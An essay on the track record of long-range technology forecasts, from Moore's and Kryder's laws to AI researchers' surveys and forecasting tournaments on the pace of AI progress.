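Many experts answered the same questions at one time in the energy surveys, so we can learn little from them about how one engineer's forecasts hold up over decades. Gordon Moore and Mark Kryder, who each have a "law" named after them, published forecasts of a compound rate, with dates, and enough time has passed to check them. Moore forecast the number of components on a chip, and Kryder forecast how densely hard disks would store data.

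### A line through five points

In 1965 *Electronics* magazine asked Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, to forecast the industry's next ten years. Integrated circuits, which combine several components on one piece of silicon, still cost more than the same circuits built from separate parts. Moore wanted to show that they would become the cheap way to make electronics.

Gordon Moore drew a line through five points showing the number of components on a chip, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The first was a single transistor from 1959, and the last was a chip with about 60 components. The number had doubled every year, so he extended the line for another decade and reached about 65,000 components in 1975.

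The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* (2005) counts nine doublings over the ten years instead of ten. This matches Moore's own figures, which rise from about 64 components to about 32,000. Growth was 87% a year rather than 100%, an error of 0.07 log points a year. Farmer and Lafond's simple formula gives about the same typical error for solar modules over ten years, and chips were improving much faster.

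Anyone who extended a straight line through the same five points would have made the same forecast, so its success is mainly evidence for extending trends. Moore did have one advantage over outsiders because, as he recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), the last point was a device in Fairchild's laboratory that the company had not yet launched.

Moore's judgement also mattered in deciding that the trend line was worth extending at all. Simply extending it proved far more accurate than the sceptics' argument, though theirs seemed like good engineering. They pointed out that only 10% to 20% of the transistors being made worked. If a chip needed eight working transistors and each had a 20% chance of working, only about three chips in a million would work. That argument assumed that yields would stay low and that transistors would fail independently of one another.

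### Splitting the trend into its causes

By 1975 Moore had co-founded Intel, and this time he went beyond the trend itself. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) split past growth into its causes. The number of components per chip had doubled every year since 1959, a gain of about 65,000-fold in sixteen years. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines, about 5 micrometres wide compared with 25 in 1961, let manufacturers fit about 32 times as many components into the same area. Together these two factors explained a 640-fold gain.

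That left a factor of about 100, which Moore attributed to "circuit and device cleverness". Designers had found ways to waste less of the chip on insulation and on connections between components.

| Source of growth | Gain, 1959 to 1975 | Doublings | Moore's view of its future in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 4.3 | No reason to expect a change |
| Finer dimensions | 32-fold | 5.0 | Room for at least as much again |
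| Cleverness | about 100-fold | 6.7 | At most another factor of four |

Moore expected chips to keep getting larger because their size depended on reducing defects, which no physical law prevented. He expected gains from clever design to run out because the most complex chip then on sale had almost no wasted space left to remove. That chip was a memory built from charge-coupled devices (CCDs), and its working parts already lay side by side.

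Without cleverness, growth would come only from the other two factors, which had produced a 640-fold gain in 16 years. That is 9.3 doublings, or one every 21 months. Moore rounded the two factors' share of past progress from 58% down to half and forecast a doubling every two years. According to the Los Angeles Times, the doubling time has averaged 21 months since 1975.

The closeness of that match depends partly on which chips one counts. The newspaper's example, an Intel processor from 2004 with 592 million transistors, implies a doubling about every 25 months since 1975. Memory chips give a faster rate. In his talk *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) expected a 64-megabit memory chip to go on sale that year. At one transistor per bit, that is 11 doublings in the 20 years since 1975, or one every 22 months. The table compares that chip with four forecasts that start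 from 32,000 components in 1975.

| Forecast from 1975 | Components in 1995 | Compared with the 64-megabit chip |
|---|---|---|
| Old trend, doubling every year | 34 billion | 512 times too high |
| Moore's forecast, with the slowdown in 1980 | 190 million | 2.8 times too high |
| Larger chips and finer dimensions only | 105 million | 1.6 times too high |
| Doubling every two years from 1975 | 34 million | Half the outcome |

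Moore's judgement clearly improved on the trend forecast here. Extending the old rate would have been wrong by a factor of about 500, while his forecast was wrong by a factor of less than three. A statistical rule could not have made the same forecast, because the data up to 1975 showed hardly any slowdown.

### Too much information

Moore's 1975 forecast would have been even better if he had predicted an immediate slowdown instead of one starting in 1980. He explained in the 1995 talk that he had chosen the later date because he knew about Intel's unreleased products. Intel was almost ready to announce a CCD memory with four times the capacity of the one on sale, and was working on another four times larger again. These chips would have kept the annual doubling going for a while.

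Intel never sold the CCDs. Engineers discovered that radioactive particles from a chip's packaging could erase stored data, and CCDs were especially sensitive to them. The rate of progress changed immediately, as Moore's calculation had implied. If the number of components on a chip starts doubling every two years instead of every year, predicting that change five years too late makes all forecasts for later dates 5.7 times too high. Moore blamed his error on "too much information".

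Moore could have seen from his own estimates that yearly doubling might not last until 1980. The industry needed five doublings by then. At their past rates, larger chips and finer dimensions would supply 2.9 of them, so cleverness would have to supply the other 2.1, or a factor of 4.3. Moore thought cleverness could still provide a factor of four at most, which is slightly less than that.

Moore had treated the new memories as a "broken leg", a special fact that justifies overruling the formula. But a trend based on products that reached the market already reflects the usual number of failures during development. Adding unreleased products to it at face value assumes that none of them will fail. Inside knowledge isn't always harmful, since the unreleased chip in Moore's 1965 data did reach the market. A forecaster should ask how many earlier products at the same stage of development went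 on sale, and how late they were.

Knowledge of mechanisms can mislead too. Early in his career Moore concluded that yields would fall to zero if silicon wafers grew beyond three-quarters of an inch across, because the quality of the crystal deteriorated so quickly. By 2006 the industry was using wafers 16 times as wide. In 1995 he could not see how conventional optics would make lines narrower than 0.18 micrometres, although he admitted that some engineers, himself included, had once said the same about one micrometre. In the 2006 chapter he described a 0.09-micrometre process entering production, while the mirror-based machines meant to replace the existing optics were still in development.

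Geometry limited cleverness, because designers could remove wasted space only until none was left. The other limits depended on the crystals and optics of the time, which many firms were paying to improve. An engineer's claim that progress must slow deserves more weight if it rests on a limit like the geometric one.

Ignoring limits worked no better. In 1975 Moore expected wafers to keep growing about as fast as chips. A colleague later pointed out that, at that rate, wafers would be 57 inches wide in 2000.

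### Whether the industry made the forecast come true

Moore's rate may have held partly because the industry adopted it as a target. He told *Scientific American* that it had become "a self-fulfilling prophecy" (Gibbs, 1997, *Gordon E. Moore*). Companies knew they had to keep up with that rate to compete, so they paid for the research needed to do it. Silicon has sold for roughly a billion dollars an acre throughout the industry's history, so a firm that fits fewer components into the same area has higher costs per component.

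This can't explain much of the first decade. Moore wrote that the industry did not analyse its pace explicitly at first, and firms could hardly aim for a rate that few people had noticed. It also explains the 1975 forecast of a slowdown poorly, because no company was trying to slow down.

The target probably mattered more later. The American industry's official roadmap called for a new manufacturing process every three years, each doubling the density of components. Once firms recognised the schedule, they began introducing a new process every two years to get ahead of one another. This raised the growth in density from 26% a year to 41%, so the target sped up progress and made the original figure too low.

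Keeping up this rate of progress also became more expensive. In 1968 Intel paid about 12,000 dollars for a typical piece of manufacturing equipment, and in 1995 Moore expected the price to reach 12 million dollars within a couple of years. Anyone forecasting progress in chips was therefore also assuming that companies would keep paying these rising costs.

An industry can also miss its targets. Hard disk makers had ambitious roadmaps and strong reasons to follow them, but they fell far behind.

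### Forty per cent a year

Mark Kryder founded a data storage research centre at Carnegie Mellon University and later became chief technology officer of Seagate, a leading disk manufacturer. Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* (2005) named the rapid growth in disk density, the number of bits per square inch of disk, after him. Kryder's early goals had gone well. In 1990 his centre set out to increase density 40-fold, and it did so in the laboratory in four years.

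In November 2006, Kryder's *Seventy Years of Disk Drives* gave dated forecasts that anyone can now check. They start from 133 gigabits per square inch in 2006 and assume growth of about 40% a year. *NAND, HDD and Tape Storage Technology Trends*, by Lauhoff and Decad of IBM (2024), gives the outcomes for 2009 and 2020. The figure for 2025 comes from IBM's later *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2026).

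| Year | Kryder's forecast (gigabits per square inch) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 500 | 530, already reached in 2009 |
| 2014 | 2,000 | Reached by about 2025, at 2,130 |
| 2020 | 14,000 | 1,300 |

Kryder's four-year forecast was excellent, and in 2010 he would have looked like one of the best forecasters in any industry. His fourteen-year forecast was too high by a factor of 11.

Disk density had grown 50-million-fold since 1956, or about 44% a year, and faster than that in the years before 2005. Kryder's forecast of 40% a year was slightly below the half-century average, so the recent boom alone does not explain his error. A purely statistical forecast from the same data would have failed too.

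Kryder also understood what physically limits a disk's density. A disk stores each bit in a patch of tiny magnetic grains. Denser storage needs smaller grains, but heat makes very small grains lose their magnetisation. He expected the recording method of the time to reach this limit at about 1,000 gigabits per square inch in around 2012, which was roughly right. More stable materials allow smaller grains, but a disk's write head can't magnetise them at normal temperatures. Heat-assisted magnetic recording solves this by briefly heating each spot with a laser.

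Moore and Kryder each saw that an important source of progress was running out. Moore lowered his forecast to account for the loss, while Kryder expected to make up for it with two technologies that nobody had yet sold, heat-assisted recording and disks patterned with a separate magnetic island for each bit. His forecast for 2020 relied on both, although his slides listed the lack of a cheap way to make the patterned disks as a major obstacle. One method needed lines 12.5 nanometres wide, which were not on the chip industry's roadmap for the next decade.

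Kryder's forecast may not have been entirely his own judgement. *Hard Drive Directions* (Anderson, 2009), by another Seagate speaker, included a roadmap with the same 40% figure and the same succession of technologies. A forecaster who consulted both men would have got Seagate's plan from each.

### The disk drive of 2020

In *After Hard Drives* (2009), Kryder and a doctoral student, Kim, compared disks with the technologies that might replace them. For the comparison, they assumed that disk density would keep growing by about 40% a year until 2020. This matched the prediction Kryder had made three years earlier, but it was not a new forecast.

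Published accounts disagree about the capacity of the drive this implied. Zyga (2009), in *What Comes After Hard Drives?*, reported a drive with two 2.5-inch disks that would hold more than 14 terabytes and cost about 40 dollars. The paper's abstract gives the same price but a capacity of about 40 terabytes. The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* (2014) also used 40 terabytes, so the website did not invent the larger figure. Growth of 40% a year for eleven years from 500 gigabytes, the capacity of a typical drive in Zyga's report, gives about 20 terabytes.

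All three figures were far too high. In 2016 Seagate's largest notebook drive held 2 terabytes on two 2.5-inch disks (Shilov, 2016, *Seagate Begins to Ship 2.5-Inch, 7mm Thick 2 TB Mobile Hard Drives*). At 11% growth a year, the same design would have held about 3 terabytes by 2020.

The 11% comes from Lauhoff and Shahidi's chart of disk density, although their table gives 8.5% a year for 2012 to 2025. Over eleven years, density grows 40-fold at 40% a year but only 3.2-fold at 11%, a 13-fold difference. The predicted price was also too low, since $40 for 14 terabytes is less than $3 per terabyte, and the average disk still cost about $15 per terabyte in 2025.

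Kryder and Kim were right about their paper's main question, whether disks would remain cheaper per terabyte than the alternatives. Flash memory cost nearly ten times as much per gigabyte as disk in 2009, and four to five times as much in 2025, when flash cost 66 to 70 dollars per terabyte. Rosenthal (2020) found that the vast majority of bytes shipped were still on hard disks. But Kryder and Kim based their conclusion on two wrong expectations, that disks would improve much faster than they did and that flash would stop improving. Makers kept flash density growing by about 30% a year by stacking cells in layers and storing several bits in each cell.

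Disks started out so much cheaper that they stayed cheaper despite a large error in the predicted rate of progress. An engineer's prediction of which technology will be cheaper in 2035 may therefore deserve more trust than the rates behind it. But Kryder did not always rank technologies correctly. In 2005 he expected small disks to replace flash cards and spread into phones and cameras, but flash replaced small disks instead.

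### Next year's technology

The seller of a new technology may keep promising it for years. Rosenthal (2025), in *Storage Roundup*, traced the expected dates for heat-assisted recording, which Seagate first demonstrated in 2002. In 2008, a Seagate chart showed it taking over starting in 2009. In 2013, Seagate expected to sell the drives in 2014, and its competitor Western Digital expected 2016. In 2018, Seagate planned its first drives for 2020 and a 48-terabyte drive for 2023.

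Rosenthal (2026) reports in *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* that Seagate began shipping heat-assisted drives in quantity in early 2025. By the spring of 2026 it was shipping 40-terabyte drives. Kryder's slides had forecast heat-assisted products for 2014, eleven years too early.

In 2008 Seagate said the technology was one year away, and in 2018 it said two. If a technology has been a year or two away for a decade, the latest promised date is a poor guide to when it will arrive. A forecaster should ask an engineer for the dates promised in earlier years as well as the current one. Seagate's dates were company announcements, though, and Rosenthal blames marketing rather than engineering for them.

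Forecasts for the whole industry were also too high, even after progress had slowed. Advanced Television's *Hard drive densities doubling by 2016* (2012) reported that analysts expected density to grow 19% a year and reach 1,800 gigabits per square inch by 2016, but it was only 1,300 in 2020. In 2014 an industry consortium projected growth of 30% a year and drives of 100 terabytes by 2025, according to AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014). The more modest roadmap in Tom's Hardware's *60TB hard drives arriving in 2028 according to industry roadmap* (2024) shows capacity growing from 40 terabytes in 2025 to 60 in 2028, or about 14% a year.

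### An engineer who expected the slowdown

David Rosenthal had worked on software at Sun Microsystems and was the fourth employee of the chip company Nvidia. He didn't build disks, but he studied the cost of keeping data for decades, which depends heavily on how fast disks get cheaper. In early 2011 most people in the field expected disk prices to keep falling by 30% to 40% a year. Rosenthal (2013) recalls in *Dr. Pangloss and the Road-Maps* that he was already predicting a marked slowdown when floods in Thailand that October destroyed 40% of the world's capacity to make disks.

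Like Moore, Rosenthal (2012) split the trend into its causes. In *BIts per square inch vs. Dollars per GB*, he attributed about three-quarters of the past fall in cost to rising density, and suggested that the rest came from growing sales, better manufacturing and competition that had driven profits down. He argued that all three had reversed, with sales of drives falling, heat-assisted drives extremely hard to make, and only a few manufacturers left.

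In 2014 Rosenthal and Preeti Gupta, a researcher at the University of California, Santa Cruz, made two projections of disk prices. One followed the industry's own roadmap, with prices falling by 20% a year, and the other had them falling by 10%. Rosenthal (2017), in *Patting Myself On The Back*, checked both against the prices paid by Backblaze, which buys disks in bulk. The price was about 5 cents per gigabyte in 2013. For 2017, the 20% projection implied 2 cents and the 10% projection 3.2 cents. The actual price was about 2.5 cents, a fall of 16% a year.

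Over the longer period from 2012 to 2025, disk prices fell by 13% a year, according to Lauhoff and Shahidi, so the outcome has stayed between the two lines.

However, Rosenthal scored his own forecast by reading prices off a graph, and he didn't say how confident he was in either of the two lines. Prices had begun to fall more slowly in 2010, so by 2014 anyone could have made a similar projection from recent data alone. The warning before the floods was harder to give and deserves more credit.

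His reasoning was also partly wrong, since he doubted that anything except rising density would reduce costs much in the medium term. Density growth of 8.5% a year explains only about three-fifths of a 13% annual fall in price. Some of the rest may be recovery from the floods, which had raised prices just before the period began.

He also overestimated the damage. He calculated that by 2020 disks would cost 130 to 300 times as much as they would have if the old trend had continued. For that to be true, the old trend would have to be prices halving every year, a much faster fall than the 30% to 40% he described elsewhere as normal.

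Rosenthal's success may reflect independence as well as skill. He had no disks to sell or company roadmap to defend, and he considered markets, factories and physics. But he was pessimistic about disks in a period when pessimism was right. In 2020 he still called his pessimism "perhaps futile", and by June 2026 he thought heat-assisted recording could speed up progress considerably. Prices over the next few years will help show whether he can recognise an acceleration as well as a slowdown.

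### Which forecasts people remember

People usually name a law after an engineer when the forecast has already held for some time. This makes engineers' forecasts look better than they are, because hardly anyone remembers the failures. Suppose 100 engineers each forecast a ten-year rate with the same typical error of 0.10 log points a year. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, about 16 of them will be within 0.02 of the actual rate by chance. Someone who studied only those 16 would greatly overestimate engineers' foresight.

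Moore recalled some forecasts that, unlike his own, were forgotten. In a talk, he described how industrial engineers at Western Electric studied the time and materials needed to make a transistor in about 1960 and estimated that the cost might eventually fall to about 60 cents. By 2006 the average transistor cost about a ten-millionth of a dollar, so the estimate was too high by a factor of about six million.

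In 1964, a year before Moore's article, several semiconductor executives gave forecasts at a conference in New York. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments expected the industry to be making 750 million logic gates (simple switching circuits) a year by about 1974. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse expected 250,000 gates on a single wafer, and Lester Hogan of Motorola expected a finished wafer to cost 10 dollars. Moore thought Haggerty perceptive and Knowles ridiculous. Knowles turned out to be right, Hogan was close after allowing for inflation and larger wafers, and Haggerty's forecast was far too low.

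One of the best-informed engineers in the industry misjudged which of his colleagues to believe. A simple calculation would have raised doubts at the time. If all three forecasts were right, the industry would need only 3,000 wafers a year, at a total cost of 30,000 dollars. At least one had to be badly wrong, although the calculation couldn't show which.

Knowles was right but did not become famous for it. *Scientific American* named the hard disk trend after Kryder in 2005, when it had already held for almost 50 years, and the trend broke about five years later.

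One way to avoid this selection is to follow someone who published a complete list of forecasts in advance. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks posted dated predictions about self-driving cars, artificial intelligence and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He has left the original wording unchanged. In his latest review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up well but had been slightly too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

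Most of the predictions give a year before which something will not happen, rather than a rate of progress, so slow progress can't prove them wrong. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027. The share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) marked the prediction as correct in mid-2026, while admitting that the date was probably far too optimistic. A forecaster who had used 2027 as an estimate of when the share would reach 30% would still have been badly misled.

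Brooks also scores his own predictions, and some cases need judgement. He predicted that 50 large American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. He originally meant taxis that drive with no human help, but he decided to count services like Waymo's, whose cars can call on remote staff when they are stuck. This made it harder for him to be right.

Brooks's list contains few forecasts of a compound rate, and he missed the most striking one in his own subject area. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times by the start of 2018. Eight years later the total was 582, plus 11 launches of the larger Falcon Heavy, which amounts to cumulative growth of about 38% a year. Brooks wrote that he had not foreseen this, but it doesn't count against him on the scorecard because he had made no specific prediction about Falcon 9.

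## AI researchers' judgements of their field's pace

Moore, Kryder and Brooks each chose what to forecast, but the economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers a set question. From 2012, he asked those he met how far their own subfield had come in the past twenty years, as a share of the distance from its starting point to human ability. Researchers ought to find this easier than predicting a date, because it asks about the past.

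AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists about 15 answers by name, so it shows individual judgements rather than an average. The last column below gives the years left if each subfield had kept the pace its researcher described.

| Subfield | Researcher and year | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 180 |
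| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | 380 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | 180 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Henry Kautz, 2016 | Over 100% | None |

If a subfield covers a share f of the distance to human-level AI in n years, the whole distance takes n/f years at a constant pace, and n/f − n years remain. Hanson guessed that his own area, the handling of probabilities, had covered 5% to 10% in 20 years, which leaves 180 to 380 years. He concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps many centuries.

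Dividing by a small share of progress magnifies any error in that share. A researcher who says 4% instead of 6% adds 167 years to the forecast, and few people could tell those two amounts of progress apart. The division also assumes that progress continues at a constant rate. If the distance covered doubles every five years, a subfield that has gone 5% of the way needs 4.3 more doublings to finish, which would take 22 years rather than 380.

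Researchers in neighbouring subfields could give very different answers. Kautz thought machines had already passed human level at constraint satisfaction, which means finding values that obey a set of rules, as in timetabling. Rossi put the closely related field of constraint reasoning at 10%. They may have differed more about what counts as human level than about the pace of progress. Peter Norvig, whose answer didn't fit a percentage, thought that computers far surpassed people at finding relevant pages, that speech recognition and translation had gone from unusable to usable, and that deeper question answering had far to go.

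### Why experience went with slower estimates

In 2016 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, asked machine learning researchers a similar question but let them count from the year they entered their subfield rather than from twenty years earlier. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* used 107 of the 111 answers, excluding people who said their subfield had already reached human level. It applied the same division to both surveys.

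| Group | People | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| Under 10 years in the subfield | 69 | 24 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 |

Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their field, and the 2016 survey suggests that this explains part of the tenfold gap between the surveys. The 142-year figure is unreliable because it comes from eight people, and one person's answer implied more than 1,000 years. The difference between the 69 newcomers and the 38 people with ten years or more is less likely to be due to chance.

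Acceleration would produce such a difference even if everybody judged the past correctly. Suppose a subfield's ability doubles every five years and has reached 20% of human level. Someone who arrived five years ago, when it stood at 10%, has seen a gain of 10 points, and at that average rate the remaining 80 would take 40 years. Someone who arrived twenty years ago has seen a gain of 18.75 points, and would estimate 85 years because their average includes the slower early years. Both estimates are far too long, since the subfield would reach human level in less than 12 years if its ability kept doubling every five.

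In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents perceived acceleration, as did four of the nine people in Hanson's survey who gave an opinion. But acceleration can't easily explain the whole gap. Counted from 2016, the newcomers' median was 28 years and the twenty-year veterans' was 146, or 5.2 times as long. If a person with five years in a subfield and one with twenty agree about what remains, the veteran's figure can be at most four times the newcomer's, even if all the progress came in the last five years.

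AI Impacts suggests that newcomers may also overrate the progress they have seen. Another possibility is that young researchers choose fast-moving subfields, while some veterans remain in ones that have slowed. Hanson's respondents included people working on analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, subfields that nobody named in the 2016 survey. Within that survey, people who named machine learning or deep learning as a whole gave answers that implied 32 years to human-level performance, and those who named a narrower subfield gave answers that implied 44. The broader estimate should be at least as long, because human-level machine learning in general ought to include the narrower fields. This suggests that people give more optimistic estimates for a broad field than for a task whose difficulties they know in detail.

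### The answers and what happened

At the pace Cardie described, AI would reach human-level language ability in 2093, and at Kautz's pace in 2196. As of December 2026, language models translate, write and answer difficult questions as well as most people or better, so both dates look far too late. The robotics answers look more plausible. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* noted in late 2025 that forecasters on the site Metaculus didn't expect robots that could do various household chores until 2032.

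Mathematics gives a sharper test, because researchers forecast specific achievements. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Their combined forecast was an even chance that AI could prove theorems fit for top journals within 22 years, and that it could solve a long-standing problem within 27 years, or by about 2050. The survey's examples of long-standing problems included the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for solving such a problem, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds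 of other open problems. Both forecasts for a long-standing problem were more than twenty years too late, and both were less than three years old.

The newcomers of 2016 now look closer to the truth than the veterans, but the veterans may have judged the past correctly. A researcher could have been right that a subfield went 5% of the way between 1992 and 2012. The error came from assuming that the pace would hold. Hanson stated that assumption openly and didn't ask the people he questioned to endorse it.

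In the 2016 survey, researchers also estimated directly when machines would outperform people at everything. The median answer was 40 years, exactly what the division gives when counted from 2016. But two-thirds of the researchers had said that progress was speeding up, so their direct forecasts should have been shorter than a straight-line extrapolation. They seem to have noticed the acceleration but left it out of their forecasts, much as people in laboratory experiments underestimate how fast a rising curve will climb. Medians can't show whether any particular researcher did this.

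### How stable the answers are

A judgement of long-run progress is more useful if the same person would give a similar one a few years later. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues recontacted all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey, and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). These 49 people's combined date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people, the 14-year change was not statistically significant. In the main surveys, which drew mostly on different people, the date moved only from 2058 to 2060.

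These are combined forecasts, and a steady average can hide large individual changes that cancel out. The Forecasting Research Institute has since followed individuals in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It asked panellists to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a "technology of the decade" and 8 a "technology of the century". The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 74% of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered again nine months later were within a point of their first answer. A whole point on that scale is a large step, so this shows only moderate stability.

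The wording of a question can change researchers' forecasts more than the passage of time does. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do so for every occupation. The combined forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The two groups may have read the questions differently, since those asked about occupations had first considered specific jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver. But a difference of 69 years is hard to justify for two events that nearly coincide.

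Researchers gave different dates for the same event depending on the question's format. Half gave the chance of reaching a milestone within a fixed number of years, such as 10, 20 and 50. The others gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that outperform people at every task, answers in the first format implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and answers in the second implied the same chance within 17. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar effect in 2019, with the second format giving dates 57% closer.

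Those dates imply very different compound rates of progress. If reaching human level required a 32-fold improvement, doing it in 17 years would take 23% a year, while doing it in 34 years would take only 11%. Grace and colleagues assigned the question formats at random, so the gap comes from how the question was asked rather than who answered it. The surveys don't show how much one researcher's answers to the two formats would differ, but a single answer could plausibly be off by that much.

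Researchers' forecasts can also change suddenly. Their combined forecast of when machines will outperform people at every task moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then another 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

### A compound rate from the 2022 tournament

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive combine a rate of progress with a guess about how far there is to go. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, came closer to asking about the rate alone. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on world politics. One question asked how much training efficiency would improve between 2012 and the end of 2024, and between 2012 and the end of 2030. It measured efficiency by how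 little computation was needed to train a new network to match AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network.

Hadshar, writing with the institute, calculated the yearly growth between the two dates in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 0.30 a year means doubling every year. The experts' forecasts implied 0.15 to 0.23 a year, and the superforecasters' implied 0.09 to 0.2. The lower figure in each range is the growth rate between the group's median 5th-percentile forecasts for the two years, and the higher figure is the rate between its median 95th-percentile forecasts. The ranges are therefore only a rough guide to a typical forecaster's uncertainty, and nobody in the tournament stated these rates directly.

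| Source | Orders of magnitude a year | Yearly factor | Factor over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.09–0.20 | 1.2–1.6 | 3.5–16 |
| Experts, 2022 | 0.15–0.23 | 1.4–1.7 | 8–24 |
| Past trend in the same measure | 0.23 | 1.7 | 26 |
| Epoch AI's extrapolation, 2023 | 0.21–0.65 | 1.6–4.5 | 18–7,900 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 0.78 | 6 | 47,000 |

The third row is the trend forecast that participants had in front of them. Efficiency had improved 44-fold in seven years, and even the experts' high forecasts did not exceed that rate. Some teams extended the trend. Others argued that such a rate is hard to sustain and usually falls back towards the average, or noted that nobody was submitting new results to the public record of the measure. A lack of submissions is a reason to expect the published figure to stop rising, but it is weak evidence of how fast the technology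 is improving.

The last row comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who measured something broader. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then modelled a model's capability as

C = k ln F + b,

where F is the computation used to train it, k is the gain from more computation, and b is the quality of the methods. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

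That sixfold rate does not settle the tournament question, which concerned one old image-recognition task and a fixed standard from 2012. Ho and colleagues measured general capability at the frontier, mostly in language models, and counted better training data as an improvement in method. Their estimate is also very uncertain. They had to infer k from three families of Meta's Llama models, and their estimates ranged from no improvement to 50-fold a year. The experts' figures fall well within that range. When they looked at the models with the best methods for their time, rather than the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

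So we can't conclude that the tournament forecasts were wrong by a factor of thousands, but people could misapply them. A forecaster who asked an expert in 2022 for "the rate of algorithmic progress" and got 0.2 might have applied it to language models, where 0.78 now seems a better central figure. The range also isn't purely practitioners' judgement, since only about two-thirds of the experts who answered worked on AI or on existential risk in general.

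Progress may also have sped up after the tournament closed. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. This doesn't prove an acceleration, since their method also reported one in 38% of simulated histories that had none. But a separate analysis of METR's task lengths had also found faster growth from 2024, with the doubling time falling from seven months to four.

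### Specialists against generalists

*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. These questions covered AI, climate technology and weapons. Experts answering in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public.

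The overall tie concealed a consistent difference in direction.

| Question | Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | Chance given to the outcome | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | Chance given to the outcome | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | Chance given to the outcome | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | Chance given to the outcome | 8.6% | 2.3% |
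| Cost of green hydrogen, 2024 | $7.50 per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 |
| CO₂ captured from air, 2024 | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.60 | 0.32 |

Experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made them less wrong about AI, where almost everyone expected too little progress, but more wrong about climate technology, where almost everyone expected too much. The pattern suggests that some of the experts' advantage on AI came from a general tendency to expect progress, rather than from knowledge of the field.

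Neither group's typical member beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Taking the median of all participants improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but didn't clearly beat the trend rule either. Many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favour simple rules. Still, a forecaster who already had the trend had little reason to expect that replacing it with a randomly chosen participant's forecast would improve accuracy.

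The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. Late in 2025, its median expert forecast that the best model would solve 14% of the problems in the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, but three different problems between them. This makes the advance look less abrupt, though it was still far ahead of the forecast.

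In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, on METR's measure. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The median expert's forecast implies doubling about every seven months, the same as METR's original long-run trend. The faster recent pace, doubling every four months, would have given about 6.4 hours. The typical expert thus did no better than extrapolating the older trend and worse than extrapolating the newer one.

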